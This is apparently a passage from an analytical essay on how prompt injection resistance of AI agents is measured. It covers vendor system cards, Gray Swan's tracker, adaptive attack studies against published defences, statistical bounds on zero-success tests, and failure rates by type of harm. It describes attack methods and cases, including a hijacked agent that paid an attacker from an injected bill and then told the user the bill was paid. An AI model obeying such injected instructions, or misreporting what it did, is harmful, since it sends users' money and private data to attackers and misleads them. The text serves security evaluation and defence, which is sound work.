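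thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol, and changed when they refuse high-risk requests after finding that their resistance to jailbreaks had declined. This shows that a newer model can be less resistant than an older one, although the decline concerns jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

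### Google and Meta

In June 2026 VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers. Google had published a model card for Gemini 3 and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework, but no prompt injection score. Meta's entry covered its open-weight Llama models, which anyone can download and run. Meta published these with a set of security tools called Purple Llama, and its only injection results were on AgentDojo. Yellow's *Study Finds Four Major AI Labs Use Incompatible Prompt Injection Metrics* summarises the comparison and reports that no two of the four developers measured the same thing.

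The comparison predates Gemini 4 and did not cover Muse Spark, Meta's newer model. Outside tests cover some of what it left out. Muse Spark had the lowest rate of any non-Claude model on the IPI benchmark in July, though that result comes from a competitor's system card.

A developer that publishes no scores may still have worked on the problem. The competition paper by Dziemian and colleagues has eleven co-authors at Meta, three at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and none at Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model in that competition.

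### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 benchmarks that cover prompt injection and other risks. Google's models resisted prompt injection best. According to iAfrica, which drew on a report by TechCrunch, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The highest success rate was 94.3%, against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

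The gap between the two Gemini models is too small to mean much, but the gap between Argon and Nemotron is very large and would remain large if the tracker counted single attempts. An attacker who succeeds 94.3% of the time within 15 independent attempts must succeed at least 17% of the time per attempt, on average.

Some of that gap may come from safeguards. Customers usually reach a closed model through its developer's service, where the developer can filter inputs and outputs. A company that downloads an open model has only the protections it adds itself. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, argues that such companies need models with reasonable behaviour built in.

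Google had no published injection scores in June, but six months later its models were the most resistant in an outside comparison. Little can therefore be inferred about a model's resistance from a lack of published scores. The earlier competition and the tracker are different tests, so comparing their results can't show how much Google improved between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 4.

Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Its money comes from investors and customers. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that it raised $40 million in a round led by the investment firms Wing VC and Madrona, and that its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Kolter also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan sells both Shade and Cygnal, a filter that blocks harmful outputs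 and tool calls, so it profits when companies worry about attacks. It developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, and on its *Latest News* page it announced a prize pool offered jointly with leading AI laboratories.

There is no sign that these ties lead to good scores, since Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection. The attacks that Gray Swan has shared with participating laboratories are a more plausible source of bias. Models trained on those attacks might do better on Gray Swan's tests than against attackers who use other methods, and developers without access to them would look worse by comparison. An independent tester with a different collection of attacks could check whether the ranking holds.

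### Whether disclosure leads to worse headlines

VentureBeat's June comparison led with the finding that attackers had hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. Anthropic had supplied that number itself, for a configuration it doesn't offer in Cowork. If it had published only the result with safeguards, the agent would have appeared almost immune. Yellow then reported the figure as 31% of scenarios, but the true share was 63%, so the mistake made the agent look half as vulnerable as it was by that measure.

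The Decoder wrote in its headline that Opus 4.5 beat its rivals but "still falls to strong attacks alarmingly often". Attacks on those rivals succeeded up to 92% of the time on the same benchmark.

But disclosure has also earned Anthropic praise. In February, VentureBeat presented the card for Opus 4.6 as the first in years to quantify the risk, because Anthropic had reported results separately by surface, number of attempts and safeguards. In July, The Decoder ran a headline suggesting that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based injection, based on the zero in Anthropic's own test. In these cases, the tone depended more on whether the number was good than on how much the developer had disclosed. A handful of articles can't show whether bad headlines drive away a developer's customers.

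Developers may have an incentive to publish selectively. Anthropic could have published any of four attack success rates for Opus 4.8 in the browser: 31.5% of attempts or 63% of scenarios without safeguards, and 0.08% of attempts or 0.8% of scenarios with them. A developer worried about headlines would publish only the 0.08% figure. One that expected every figure to look bad could publish nothing, so that journalists would have no number to put in a headline.

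OpenAI reasonably chooses not to describe every protection, because a detailed description can help an attacker get past it. An attacker seems much less likely to benefit from knowing how many attempts a test included, whether the safeguards were on, or what the reported percentage counts.

Outside testing gives developers less reason to stay silent, because Gray Swan can publish a score for a model whose developer has published none. Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". But a ranking could also encourage developers to train for one company's benchmark, and a single percentage per model would be as easy to misread as the 31%.

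### Comparing the figures

The table covers indirect injection only. "Unclear" means that the developer's card or the press coverage does not settle the point.

| Model and surface | Attacker | Safeguards | What the figure counts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | Automated, 100 attempts per environment | Off / improved set | Attacks encountered | 8.0% / 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Red-teamers, 10 attempts per scenario | Off / auto mode | Attempts | 31.5% / 0.08% |
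| Opus 4.8, browser | Same test | Off / auto mode | Scenarios | 63% / 0.8% |
| Opus 5, browser | Same test | Off / auto mode | Attempts | 3.70% / 0% |
| Opus 5, browser | Same test | Off / auto mode | Scenarios | 9% / 0% |
| Opus 5, code repository | Shade, 200 attempts per scenario | Off / probes | Attempts | 0.56% / 0.18% |
| Opus 5, desktop | Shade, 200 attempts per scenario | Off / probes | Attempts | 0.54% / 0.25% |
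| GPT-5.6 Sol, connectors | Known attacks, number of attempts unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, tools and outside content | GPT-Red, number of attempts unclear | Unclear | Queries to the model | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, tools and outside content | GPT-Red, number of attempts unclear | Unclear | Queries to the model | 0.21% |
| Opus 5, several surfaces | 1,130 Gray Swan attacks | Off | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
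| GPT-5.6 Sol, several surfaces | 1,130 Gray Swan attacks | Unclear | Success within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, several surfaces | 1,810 Gray Swan attacks | Unclear | Success within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, several surfaces | 1,810 Gray Swan attacks | On | Success within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, surface unclear | Gray Swan tracker | Unclear | Success within 15 attempts | 2.3% |
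| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, surface unclear | Gray Swan tracker | Unclear | Success within 15 attempts | 94.3% |

The safest comparisons are between two results from the same test. They show that auto mode sharply reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.8, that Opus 5 resisted the red-teamers' attacks much better than Opus 4.8 did, and that Astra was more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can also use Gray Swan's results to compare developers, as long as the attack set is the same and they account for safeguards that may have been on for some models and off for others.

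Astra's 0.21% against GPT-Red is almost the same as Opus 5's 0.2% for a single attempt on the IPI benchmark, but the attacks were different, so these figures do not show that the two models are equally resistant. They can be compared roughly through GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested on both versions of Gray Swan's test. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on the smaller set, and Astra's was about a third of Sol's on the larger one. This suggests that Opus 5 resists these attacks better than Astra, unless the April attacks would have been unusually effective against Opus 5. Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% cannot be compared with these rates without a result from the tracker for one of these models.

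## What happens when attackers adapt to the defence

Many of the attacks behind published success rates are older than the defence they are used to test. Testers replay attacks that were written against other models or before the developer added the latest safeguard. A static test like this uses a fixed set of attacks written without regard to the defence. It measures resistance to known attacks, which is useful because real attackers reuse them too. It gives little information about how well the defence resists an attacker who fails, works out why, and tries something else.

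An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. Suppose the company that received the vendor's email installs a classifier for hidden instructions. A static tester sends the same email again, the classifier flags it, and the tester records a blocked attack. An adaptive attacker might know from the product's documentation that the classifier exists. They can see whether the confidential messages arrive, and if none do, they can send a different email the next day. This attacker has some knowledge of the defence, some feedback and multiple attempts. Researchers give simulated attackers very different amounts of each, so an adaptive success rate is hard to interpret without knowing those amounts.

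### New attacks on a model that resisted the old ones

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an early official comparison, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes tests of an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This version resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and AgentDojo's developers had found it to be one of the most resistant models they tested.

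The institute's staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and tested them on tasks they had set aside, so they could not tailor the attacks to the requests in the final test. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks.

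The red-teamers wrote the new attacks for AgentDojo's office environment, but the attacks also worked in its travel, chat and banking environments. CAISI concludes that a real attacker may succeed without detailed information about the environment.

The institute also tested whether repeating an attack helped. Across five harmful goals, the average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If all five goals had been equally easy, 25 attempts would have raised the rate to almost 100%, so the agent must have resisted at least one goal nearly every time. Repeating an attack helped the attacker less than writing a better one, though this comparison is rough because the two experiments used different goals.

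Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old and ran without extra safeguards, so the 81% is not a reliable estimate for current products. The study still clearly shows that a model can improve greatly against known attacks and remain easy to hijack with new ones.

### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader test, in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities attacked 12 published defences. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Two of the 12 protect only against jailbreaks.

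All of their attackers worked in a loop. The attacker proposes some text, tries it on the defended model, scores the result, and uses the score to propose something better. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- A gradient-based attacker uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of wording will bring it closer to the goal. This requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers found it unreliable.
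- A reinforcement-learning attacker, like PISmith or RL-Hammer, learns from a reward for each success.
- A search-based attacker keeps a pool of attacks, has a language model vary the best ones, and discards the rest.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, took part in an online competition.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work. They checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated judge is itself a model that an attack can fool.

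| Defence | Type | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt change | Above 95% |
| Sandwiching | Prompt change | Above 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks only) | Prompt change | 98% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks only) | Training | 100% |
| PromptGuard, Protect AI, Model Armor | Classifier | Above 90% each |
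| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test of the input | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run on masked input | 95% |

AgentDojo's static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. MELON had let through 3.9% of the fixed attacks in the *PIPETTE* tests, though on a different model. The table's rows can't be ranked against each other because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure, and these procedures differ.

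The human attackers did at least as well as the automated ones. They produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting, 178 against sandwiching and 69 against MELON. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the static attack never succeeded, the search-based attacker succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants succeeded in 100%. A case counted as a human success if at least one of the hundreds of participants beat it, so the 100% does not measure any one attacker's chance of success.

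The failure of MetaSecAlign and StruQ is relevant to developers who train their models on past attacks. Nasr and colleagues compare it to earlier experience with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of manipulated pictures gave little protection against new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the current version of the model throughout training did help, but only against the types of attack used in training.

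They still consider classifiers useful, because a classifier is easy to install and stops unsophisticated attacks, but they object to treating a low success rate for static attacks as evidence of robustness. A test can show that a defence is broken, but the best result a defence can get is to survive a serious attempt to break it.

### An attacker with less information

Some attackers in this study received a classifier's confidence score after every attempt, and the researchers assumed that attackers had plentiful computing power. The attacker in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) has much less help. It does not know which defence the agent has, and it never sees the agent's reasoning or tool calls. It learns only how many times each injection succeeded.

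AutoDojo starts with a few known attacks and ranks them by how many times each succeeded. A language model examines the ranking, suggests why some attacks worked and others failed, and writes a new one. AutoDojo tries the new attack on the defended agent and adds the result to the ranking. It normally repeats this six times for each harmful goal. Each attack has to use the same text for several user requests, because someone who plants an injection in a hotel review does not know what the user will ask.

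The researchers tested ten defences on five models. The results for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model that was easy to hijack, include the seven defences that had substantially reduced the success of the static attack:

| Defence | Static attack | AutoDojo | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 67% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 44% |
| ProtectAI (classifier) | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47% |
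| DataFilter (model that removes injected instructions) | 12.6% | 33.4% | 65% |
| DRIFT (planned steps, with a model judging departures) | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49% |
| Progent (rules on tool calls) | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63% |
| ROPE (blocks sensitive values from outside content) | 6.4% | 4.4% | 60% |
| CaMeL (plans from the user's request alone) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26% |

Ma and colleagues highlight the first five defences in this table, from PIGuard to Progent. AutoDojo raised the attack success rate against all of them except Progent. It also failed to raise the rate against ROPE and CaMeL. In some cases AutoDojo did worse than the static attack, partly because the test requires the attacker to submit something new. A real attacker could use whichever text worked better, so the higher of the two success rates is the safer one to use.

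In one of the PIGuard cases, the injection was in a bill the user had asked the agent to pay. The agent used its payment authority to send money to the attacker's account and told the user it had paid the bill.

The success rate against PIGuard also depended on how much the user left for the agent to find out. It was 17% when the user's request specified everything, 31% when the agent had to get a detail, such as an amount or a payee, from outside content, and 54% when it had to get the task itself from that content, as with a to-do list. The last figure is imprecise because it comes from only 24 cases based on four user tasks, but the same ordering appeared in most of the other tests of prompt changes and filters.

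Giving the attacker more rounds made little difference. Its success rate against PIGuard was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after 12. Most of the successful attacks therefore came within the first two rounds, so a developer could not count on noticing a long series of failed attempts before the first success.

The choice of model mattered more than most of the defences. Against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, AutoDojo succeeded 1.8% of the time, and the agent completed 70% of its ordinary tasks. GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard was far easier to hijack and much less useful. A model's own resistance to injection can also make a defence look good in a static test. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against the unprotected Haiku only 0.3% of the time, so the attack success rate would have been close to zero with any filter added.

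A test can be adaptive and still use a weak attacker. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive attacks the same number of trials as AutoDojo. The best of them succeeded against DataFilter only 5.7% of the time, compared with 33.4% for AutoDojo and 12.6% for the old static attack. A developer who had used one of those four tools would have concluded that adaptation made no difference. However, the four earlier attacks had smaller budgets than their creators recommend, and the two that use reinforcement learning improved against nearly every defence with more training. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues showed the same problem in image recognition by breaking 13 defences that their developers had already tested against adaptive attacks.

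### Defences that held

The three defences that AutoDojo failed to weaken on GPT-4o-mini all restrict what the agent can do instead of trying to recognise malicious text. Ma and colleagues point out that none of the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* was of this type. The earlier study is therefore strong evidence against relying on prompts, training or classifiers, but it does not show that every defence fails.

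The case for Progent still has gaps. On GPT-4o-mini, the difference between 8.2% and 7.7% is about two cases out of 389, and on three of the other four models AutoDojo did slightly better than the static attack, though its success rate there never exceeded 5%. The researchers ran each test once and do not treat small differences as findings. To save money, they developed the attacks against a version of Progent in which a cheaper model wrote the rules, then measured success against the version in which GPT-4o wrote them. An attacker who practised on the GPT-4o version might do better.

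Resisting attacks is also less impressive if the agent can no longer do its job. On AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 47% of ordinary tasks without a defence and 7% with Progent. ROPE did better, with 43% of tasks completed and 2.9% of attacks succeeding. However, its lead developer is also the lead author of *AutoDojo*, so an independent test would be valuable.

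*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026) tested an attack designed specifically for Progent. The researchers ran AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and targeted the language model that drafts Progent's rules, which is the part most likely to be open to manipulation. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% of the time with Progent. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time with Progent.

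These averages cover three environments. In the simulated office, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so those results can't show whether the defence works. In the other two, banking and chat, the standard attack succeeded on average about 39% of the time without Progent and 6% with it, while the adaptive attack succeeded 4% of the time against Progent. The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard attack in chat and slightly more often in banking (3.7% compared with 1.9%).

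An adaptive attack did worse than a standard one, which suggests that it was not very strong. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording they aimed at the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. AutoDojo reports a similar result. When the attacker was given extra information about PIGuard, including the classifier's internal scores, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because it concentrated on getting past the classifier and wrote text that the agent was less likely to follow.

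The study was also limited to eight user tasks per environment, one hand-written attack and one weak agent. The researchers had the same small model write Progent's rules, whereas Progent's developers used GPT-4o. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle. Under the standard attack, the agent completed 27% of its tasks with Progent, down from 45% without it, and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

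The three repeated runs gave very similar results, but this shows only that the measurement is stable. Progent's developers had also tried adaptive attacks, which succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, so three groups have now failed to find a large weakness. None of them has shown that a determined attacker would fail too. Narisetty and colleagues name the most important missing test, an attack that uses only actions the rules permit. Redirecting an invoice payment to another account could be one such attack.

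### What zero successes can prove

Some recent tests of commercial agents have found no successful attacks. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans for Claude Code, its coding agent, and supported the decision with an evaluation it had commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. Willison (2026) quotes the main result in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Trajectory Labs used 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

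Zero successes do not imply a success rate of zero, but they do limit how high the rate is likely to be. As in the formula for ASR at k, n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p will all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n

With 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4%. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time.

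The attempts were probably not independent, however, because Trajectory Labs ran each of the 72 scenarios ten times, and an agent that resists an attack once is likely to resist it again. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, the test would amount to 72 independent trials, and the upper bound would rise to about 4%. The appropriate upper bound is between 0.4% and 4%, depending on how much the outcome varies between runs of the same scenario.

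More runs of the same scenarios would lower the first bound but not the second. To bring the second below 1%, a tester would need about 300 different scenarios with no successful attacks. The same calculation gives the upper limit of about 2% for Opus 5, which had no successful attacks against it in the browser test.

Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. The formula treats the scenarios as a random sample of the attacks the agent will face, but real attackers choose whatever works. With PIGuard defending GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo's static attack had no successes in 389 cases, which gives an upper bound of 0.8% on its success rate if every case counts as independent. But AutoDojo succeeded in 28% of the same cases.

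Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported success rates of 60% to 80% against Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode, in samples of five runs each. Crosley (2026) notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger does not present these as general success rates. Three successes in five runs are consistent with a true rate of about 15% to 95%. But even 15% is far above 4%, so his method must differ in some important way from the attacks that Trajectory Labs sampled.

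This attack may not count as prompt injection. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepted a reader's argument that it falls outside the classic definition. If so, both results can be right, and the zero is still a valid measure of resistance to the injections in the test, but the distinction would matter little to a company whose agent has run an attacker's code.

Anthropic's announcement also describes a test with 1,053 paid developers. Partway through each session, the company replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands, but would still have let through about one in nine. The zero in the Trajectory Labs test is therefore probably largely due to models not following the injected instructions, rather than to auto mode catching every harmful action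 afterwards.

Willison was convinced that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. That confirmation has since become more important, because Anthropic announced in a 22 October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

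### Whether adaptive tests favour the attacker

A developer could reply that adaptive tests are unfair because a real attacker does not have the defence's source code, a classifier's confidence scores or the chance to make thousands of attempts. Someone who emails the same company hundreds of times will probably attract attention, and often cannot tell whether an attempt failed because a classifier or a rule blocked it or because the user never opened the message.

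Nasr and colleagues largely accept the factual part of this. They say they wanted to find out whether a defence works, and did not study how hard it is to break. They follow the long-standing security principle of assuming that the attacker knows the design, because designs leak and a defence that depends on secrecy fails when they do. A success rate of 95% under these conditions means that the defence can be beaten, not that 95% of real attacks will succeed.

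The reply is less convincing as a reason to trust the static figure instead. MELON is the clearest case, because researchers attacked it both with and without knowledge of how it works. Full knowledge raised the success rate from 76% to 95%, so most of the attacker's success did not depend on knowing the defence, although it still depended on feedback and computing power. AutoDojo's attacker had neither inside knowledge nor detailed feedback, and it still found working attacks against a classifier with a perfect static score. Its 28% success rate against PIGuard is much lower than the 71% in the earlier study. The models and test conditions differed, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if the attacker's resources matter.

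Even AutoDojo's attacker has the advantage of being able to test a text on the defended agent and count the successes, which is often hard to do in practice. It is fairly easy with a widely sold product, because an attacker can buy a subscription, set up their own mailbox and practise there without alerting any victim. The developer might detect this and close the account, but the attacker can open another. Feedback is also easy to get when the goal is theft, because the attacker receives the money or the data.

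A company that builds an agent for internal use is in a better position, because an outsider cannot buy a copy and may not know its model, tools or rules. The attacker can still develop an attack on another agent and hope that it transfers, as the red-team attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did between environments. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks in the Gray Swan competition transferred mostly from more resistant models to less resistant ones. An attack is therefore more likely to work on an internal agent if it has beaten a public model more resistant than the agent's own than if it has beaten only less resistant ones.

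## Failure rates for payments, private data and other high-risk tasks

An attacker who can adapt to a defence can also choose which of the agent's abilities to target. Suppose a developer tests an email and payments agent with 2,000 injections. In 1,900 of them, the attacker wants something minor, such as a misfiled message, and succeeds 19 times, or 1%. In the other 100, the attacker wants the agent to send money, and succeeds 20 times, or 20%. The developer can truthfully report that the agent blocked 1,961 of 2,000 attacks, or 98%. But for an attacker who wants money, the relevant block rate is 80%.

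The overall attack success rate is a weighted average. Each category's rate counts in proportion to its share of the tests:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

The developer sets these weights by deciding which tests to write. If half the tests had been payments, the same agent would have blocked 89.5% of attacks. An update can also raise the overall blocked-attack rate while making payments less safe. If a new version cuts the failure rate for minor harms from 1% to 0.2% but raises it for payments from 20% to 30%, the overall rate rises slightly, to 98.3%.

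A reader who knows the average attack success rate and a category's share of the tests can at least work out the worst case for that category. With an average of 1.95% and payments at 5% of the tests, the rate for payments would be 39% (1.95% divided by 5%) if every successful attack had involved a payment. If payments had made up less than 1.95% of the tests, the agent could have lost money in every payment test and the developer could still have advertised that it blocked 98% of attacks.

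### What makes a task high-risk

Some injected actions do much more damage than others, so a tester has to decide which ones need a separate failure rate. The size of the loss, whether anyone can reverse it, and who bears it all matter.

| What the injection makes the agent do | Possible loss | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark an email as read | Usually small, large if it hides a deadline | Yes, if the user notices in time | The user |
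| Order the wrong product | The price | Usually, by returning it | The user or the shop |
| Pay an invoice into the attacker's account | The amount of the invoice | Often not, once the attacker has withdrawn the money | The account holder or a bank |
| Send patients' records to a stranger | Severe for some patients | No | The patients |

An agent's task is high-risk if one successful injection could cause a serious loss that either cannot be fully reversed or falls on people who had no say in using the agent. The patients in the last row, for example, did not choose their clinic's software and cannot switch it off.

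Small losses to a company can also add up, even if each one looks like a one-off exception. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) studies direct attacks in which customers persuade a company's service agent to give them benefits they are not entitled to.

Testers should sort results by what an injection could make the agent do, rather than by what the user asked for. In the attacks on the Comet browser, the user asked only for a summary of a web page but had their email stolen. Sorting by request would put that theft under web browsing, alongside harmless failures.

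### ChatGPT agent's results by type of harm

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) contains the clearest breakdown of this kind from a major developer. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined Operator's browser with OpenAI's research tool and connections to services such as Google Drive. The card reports the share of test cases in which the model resisted the attack:

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 | Operator with GPT-4o |
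|---|---|---|---|
| Text browser, synthetic examples | 99.5% | Not given | Not given |
| Visual browser, irrelevant instructions | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Visual browser, leaking data already in the context window | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Visual browser, fetching data and then leaking it | 67% | 75% | 58% |

In the visual browser, attempts to make the agent follow an irrelevant instruction succeeded 5% of the time, and attempts to make it find private data and send it to the attacker succeeded 33% of the time. The 33% rate is surprising because having to find the data first gives the agent an extra step at which to fail or notice something wrong. OpenAI does not explain the rate, and the attacks in that test may have been better. The 33% result is also the more worrying of the two exfiltration results, because these attacks can reach files that the user never opened during the session.

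The 99.5% figure is the least informative. That test included some exfiltration attempts as well as irrelevant instructions, but OpenAI generated its examples synthetically, whereas the 95% comes from scenarios that red-teamers had found. The two tests also used different browsers, so the drop from 99.5% to 95% has at least two possible causes.

Whether ChatGPT agent improved on Operator depends on how the three visual-browser tests are weighted, so a developer that published only an average could choose weights that favor either one. If the tests count equally, Operator with o3 scores slightly higher, at 81.3% against 80.0%. If irrelevant instructions count for 80% and each kind of exfiltration for 10%, ChatGPT agent scores higher, at 90.5% against 86.7%.

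These figures are for the model alone. OpenAI also used monitors and filters, switched off ChatGPT's memory so that an injection could not steal data from it, limited what the agent's terminal could download, and required users to watch the agent on sensitive sites. Attacks on the finished product would presumably have succeeded less than 33% of the time, but the card gives no figure.

The card also gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals for the injection tests. If each test had 100 cases, the 95% interval would be about 57% to 76% for the 67% result, and about 65% to 83% for the 75% result from Operator with o3. With intervals that wide, the apparent decline could be due to chance. OpenAI calculates intervals for its capability tests in the same card, but warns that they can be too narrow because its method ignores differences between problems.

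None of the four rows covers payments. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that the agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in a test. It also reports that the agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, compared with 98% for Operator with o3. These percentages measure refusals of the user's own requests, with no third party trying to hijack the agent, so they are not blocked-attack rates.

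OpenAI's main injection scores since then do not separate types of harm. According to VentureBeat, the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 contains a single score, for known attacks through connectors. The later cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra divide results by the route of the attack, or into direct and indirect injection. OpenAI's message-board test for Astra included attempts to obtain private information, but OpenAI reported only one combined rate. Given its other results, Astra is very probably much better than ChatGPT agent at resisting exfiltration, but OpenAI has not published a newer figure to compare with the 67%.

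### Claude Opus 4.6 by surface

Anthropic divides its results in another way, by the surface on which the agent works. Its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives these attack success rates:

| Surface | Single attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios beaten, no safeguards | Scenarios beaten, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository, 200 attempts per scenario | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Browser, 10 attempts per scenario | 0.49% | 2.83% | 0.77% |
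| Desktop, 200 attempts per scenario | 17.8% | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The browser row reports results without extended thinking, the only mode in which Anthropic tested browser use with safeguards. The other rows report results with extended thinking.

The first and last rows could lead a company to opposite conclusions about whether Opus 4.6 is safe to use, but the tests differed in the strength of the attacker as well as the surface. Anthropic had asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker for the desktop test because Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had already reached 0% on the old version. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also scored 0% on the old version, but the stronger attacker succeeded against the same model, on the same surface, in more than three-quarters of scenarios. VentureBeat was therefore wrong to describe the desktop result as what happens when someone moves "that same attack" from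 a coding environment to a graphical one.

Anthropic adds that it had optimized this attacker against Claude, that the agent could always find the injection, and that the scenarios were simplified, so it expects lower rates in real use. That seems right, although a patient attacker who bought the product and practised on it would have some of the same advantages.

The samples are also small. At 200 attempts, the desktop results for every model in the card are multiples of one-fourteenth, which fits the 14 desktop scenarios that Anthropic later reported for Opus 5. If this test also had 14 scenarios, attackers beat Opus 4.6 in 11 of them without safeguards (95% interval about 49% to 95%) and in eight with safeguards (about 29% to 82%). The coding results are all multiples of one-fortieth, which suggests 40 scenarios. Zero successes in 40 scenarios are compatible with a true rate of up to about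 7%.

Attacks on later models have succeeded more often in coding than on the desktop, the reverse of the earlier results. Against Opus 5 without safeguards, attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 coding scenarios but in only one of 14 desktop scenarios. Anthropic reports that, in its agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection in coding, desktop and browser use. The attackers had also changed since February, so the coding result does not show that Opus 5 resists attacks in coding less well than Opus 4.6 did. In the browser, the success rate per attempt without safeguards was below 1% for Opus 4.6 in February and 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in May, after Anthropic had replaced its automated attacker with professional red-teamers. VentureBeat gives 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 on the newer test. A buyer therefore cannot conclude from any one system card that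 coding agents are safe and desktop agents are not.

The surface an agent works on is also only a rough guide to the type of harm. A desktop agent can rename a file or empty a bank account, and each would count once in the desktop row.

### The Gray Swan competitions by setting and by harm

In Gray Swan's public competition, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents with text-based tools, 3.13% on agents that operated a screen, and 2.51% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have been harder to attack because they came from real transcripts, which more closely resemble what models see in safety training. If so, the rate for coding agents was lower partly because of how the organisers built the scenarios.

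The pooled order also fails for some models. Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, was weaker when operating a screen (1.1%) than when using text-based tools (0.6%). Dziemian and colleagues call it the only exception, but their figures show the same pattern for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant model, with 16.2% on screens and 8.9% with text-based tools. Someone choosing a model for desktop work would learn more from the 16.2% than from Gemini's overall 8.5%.

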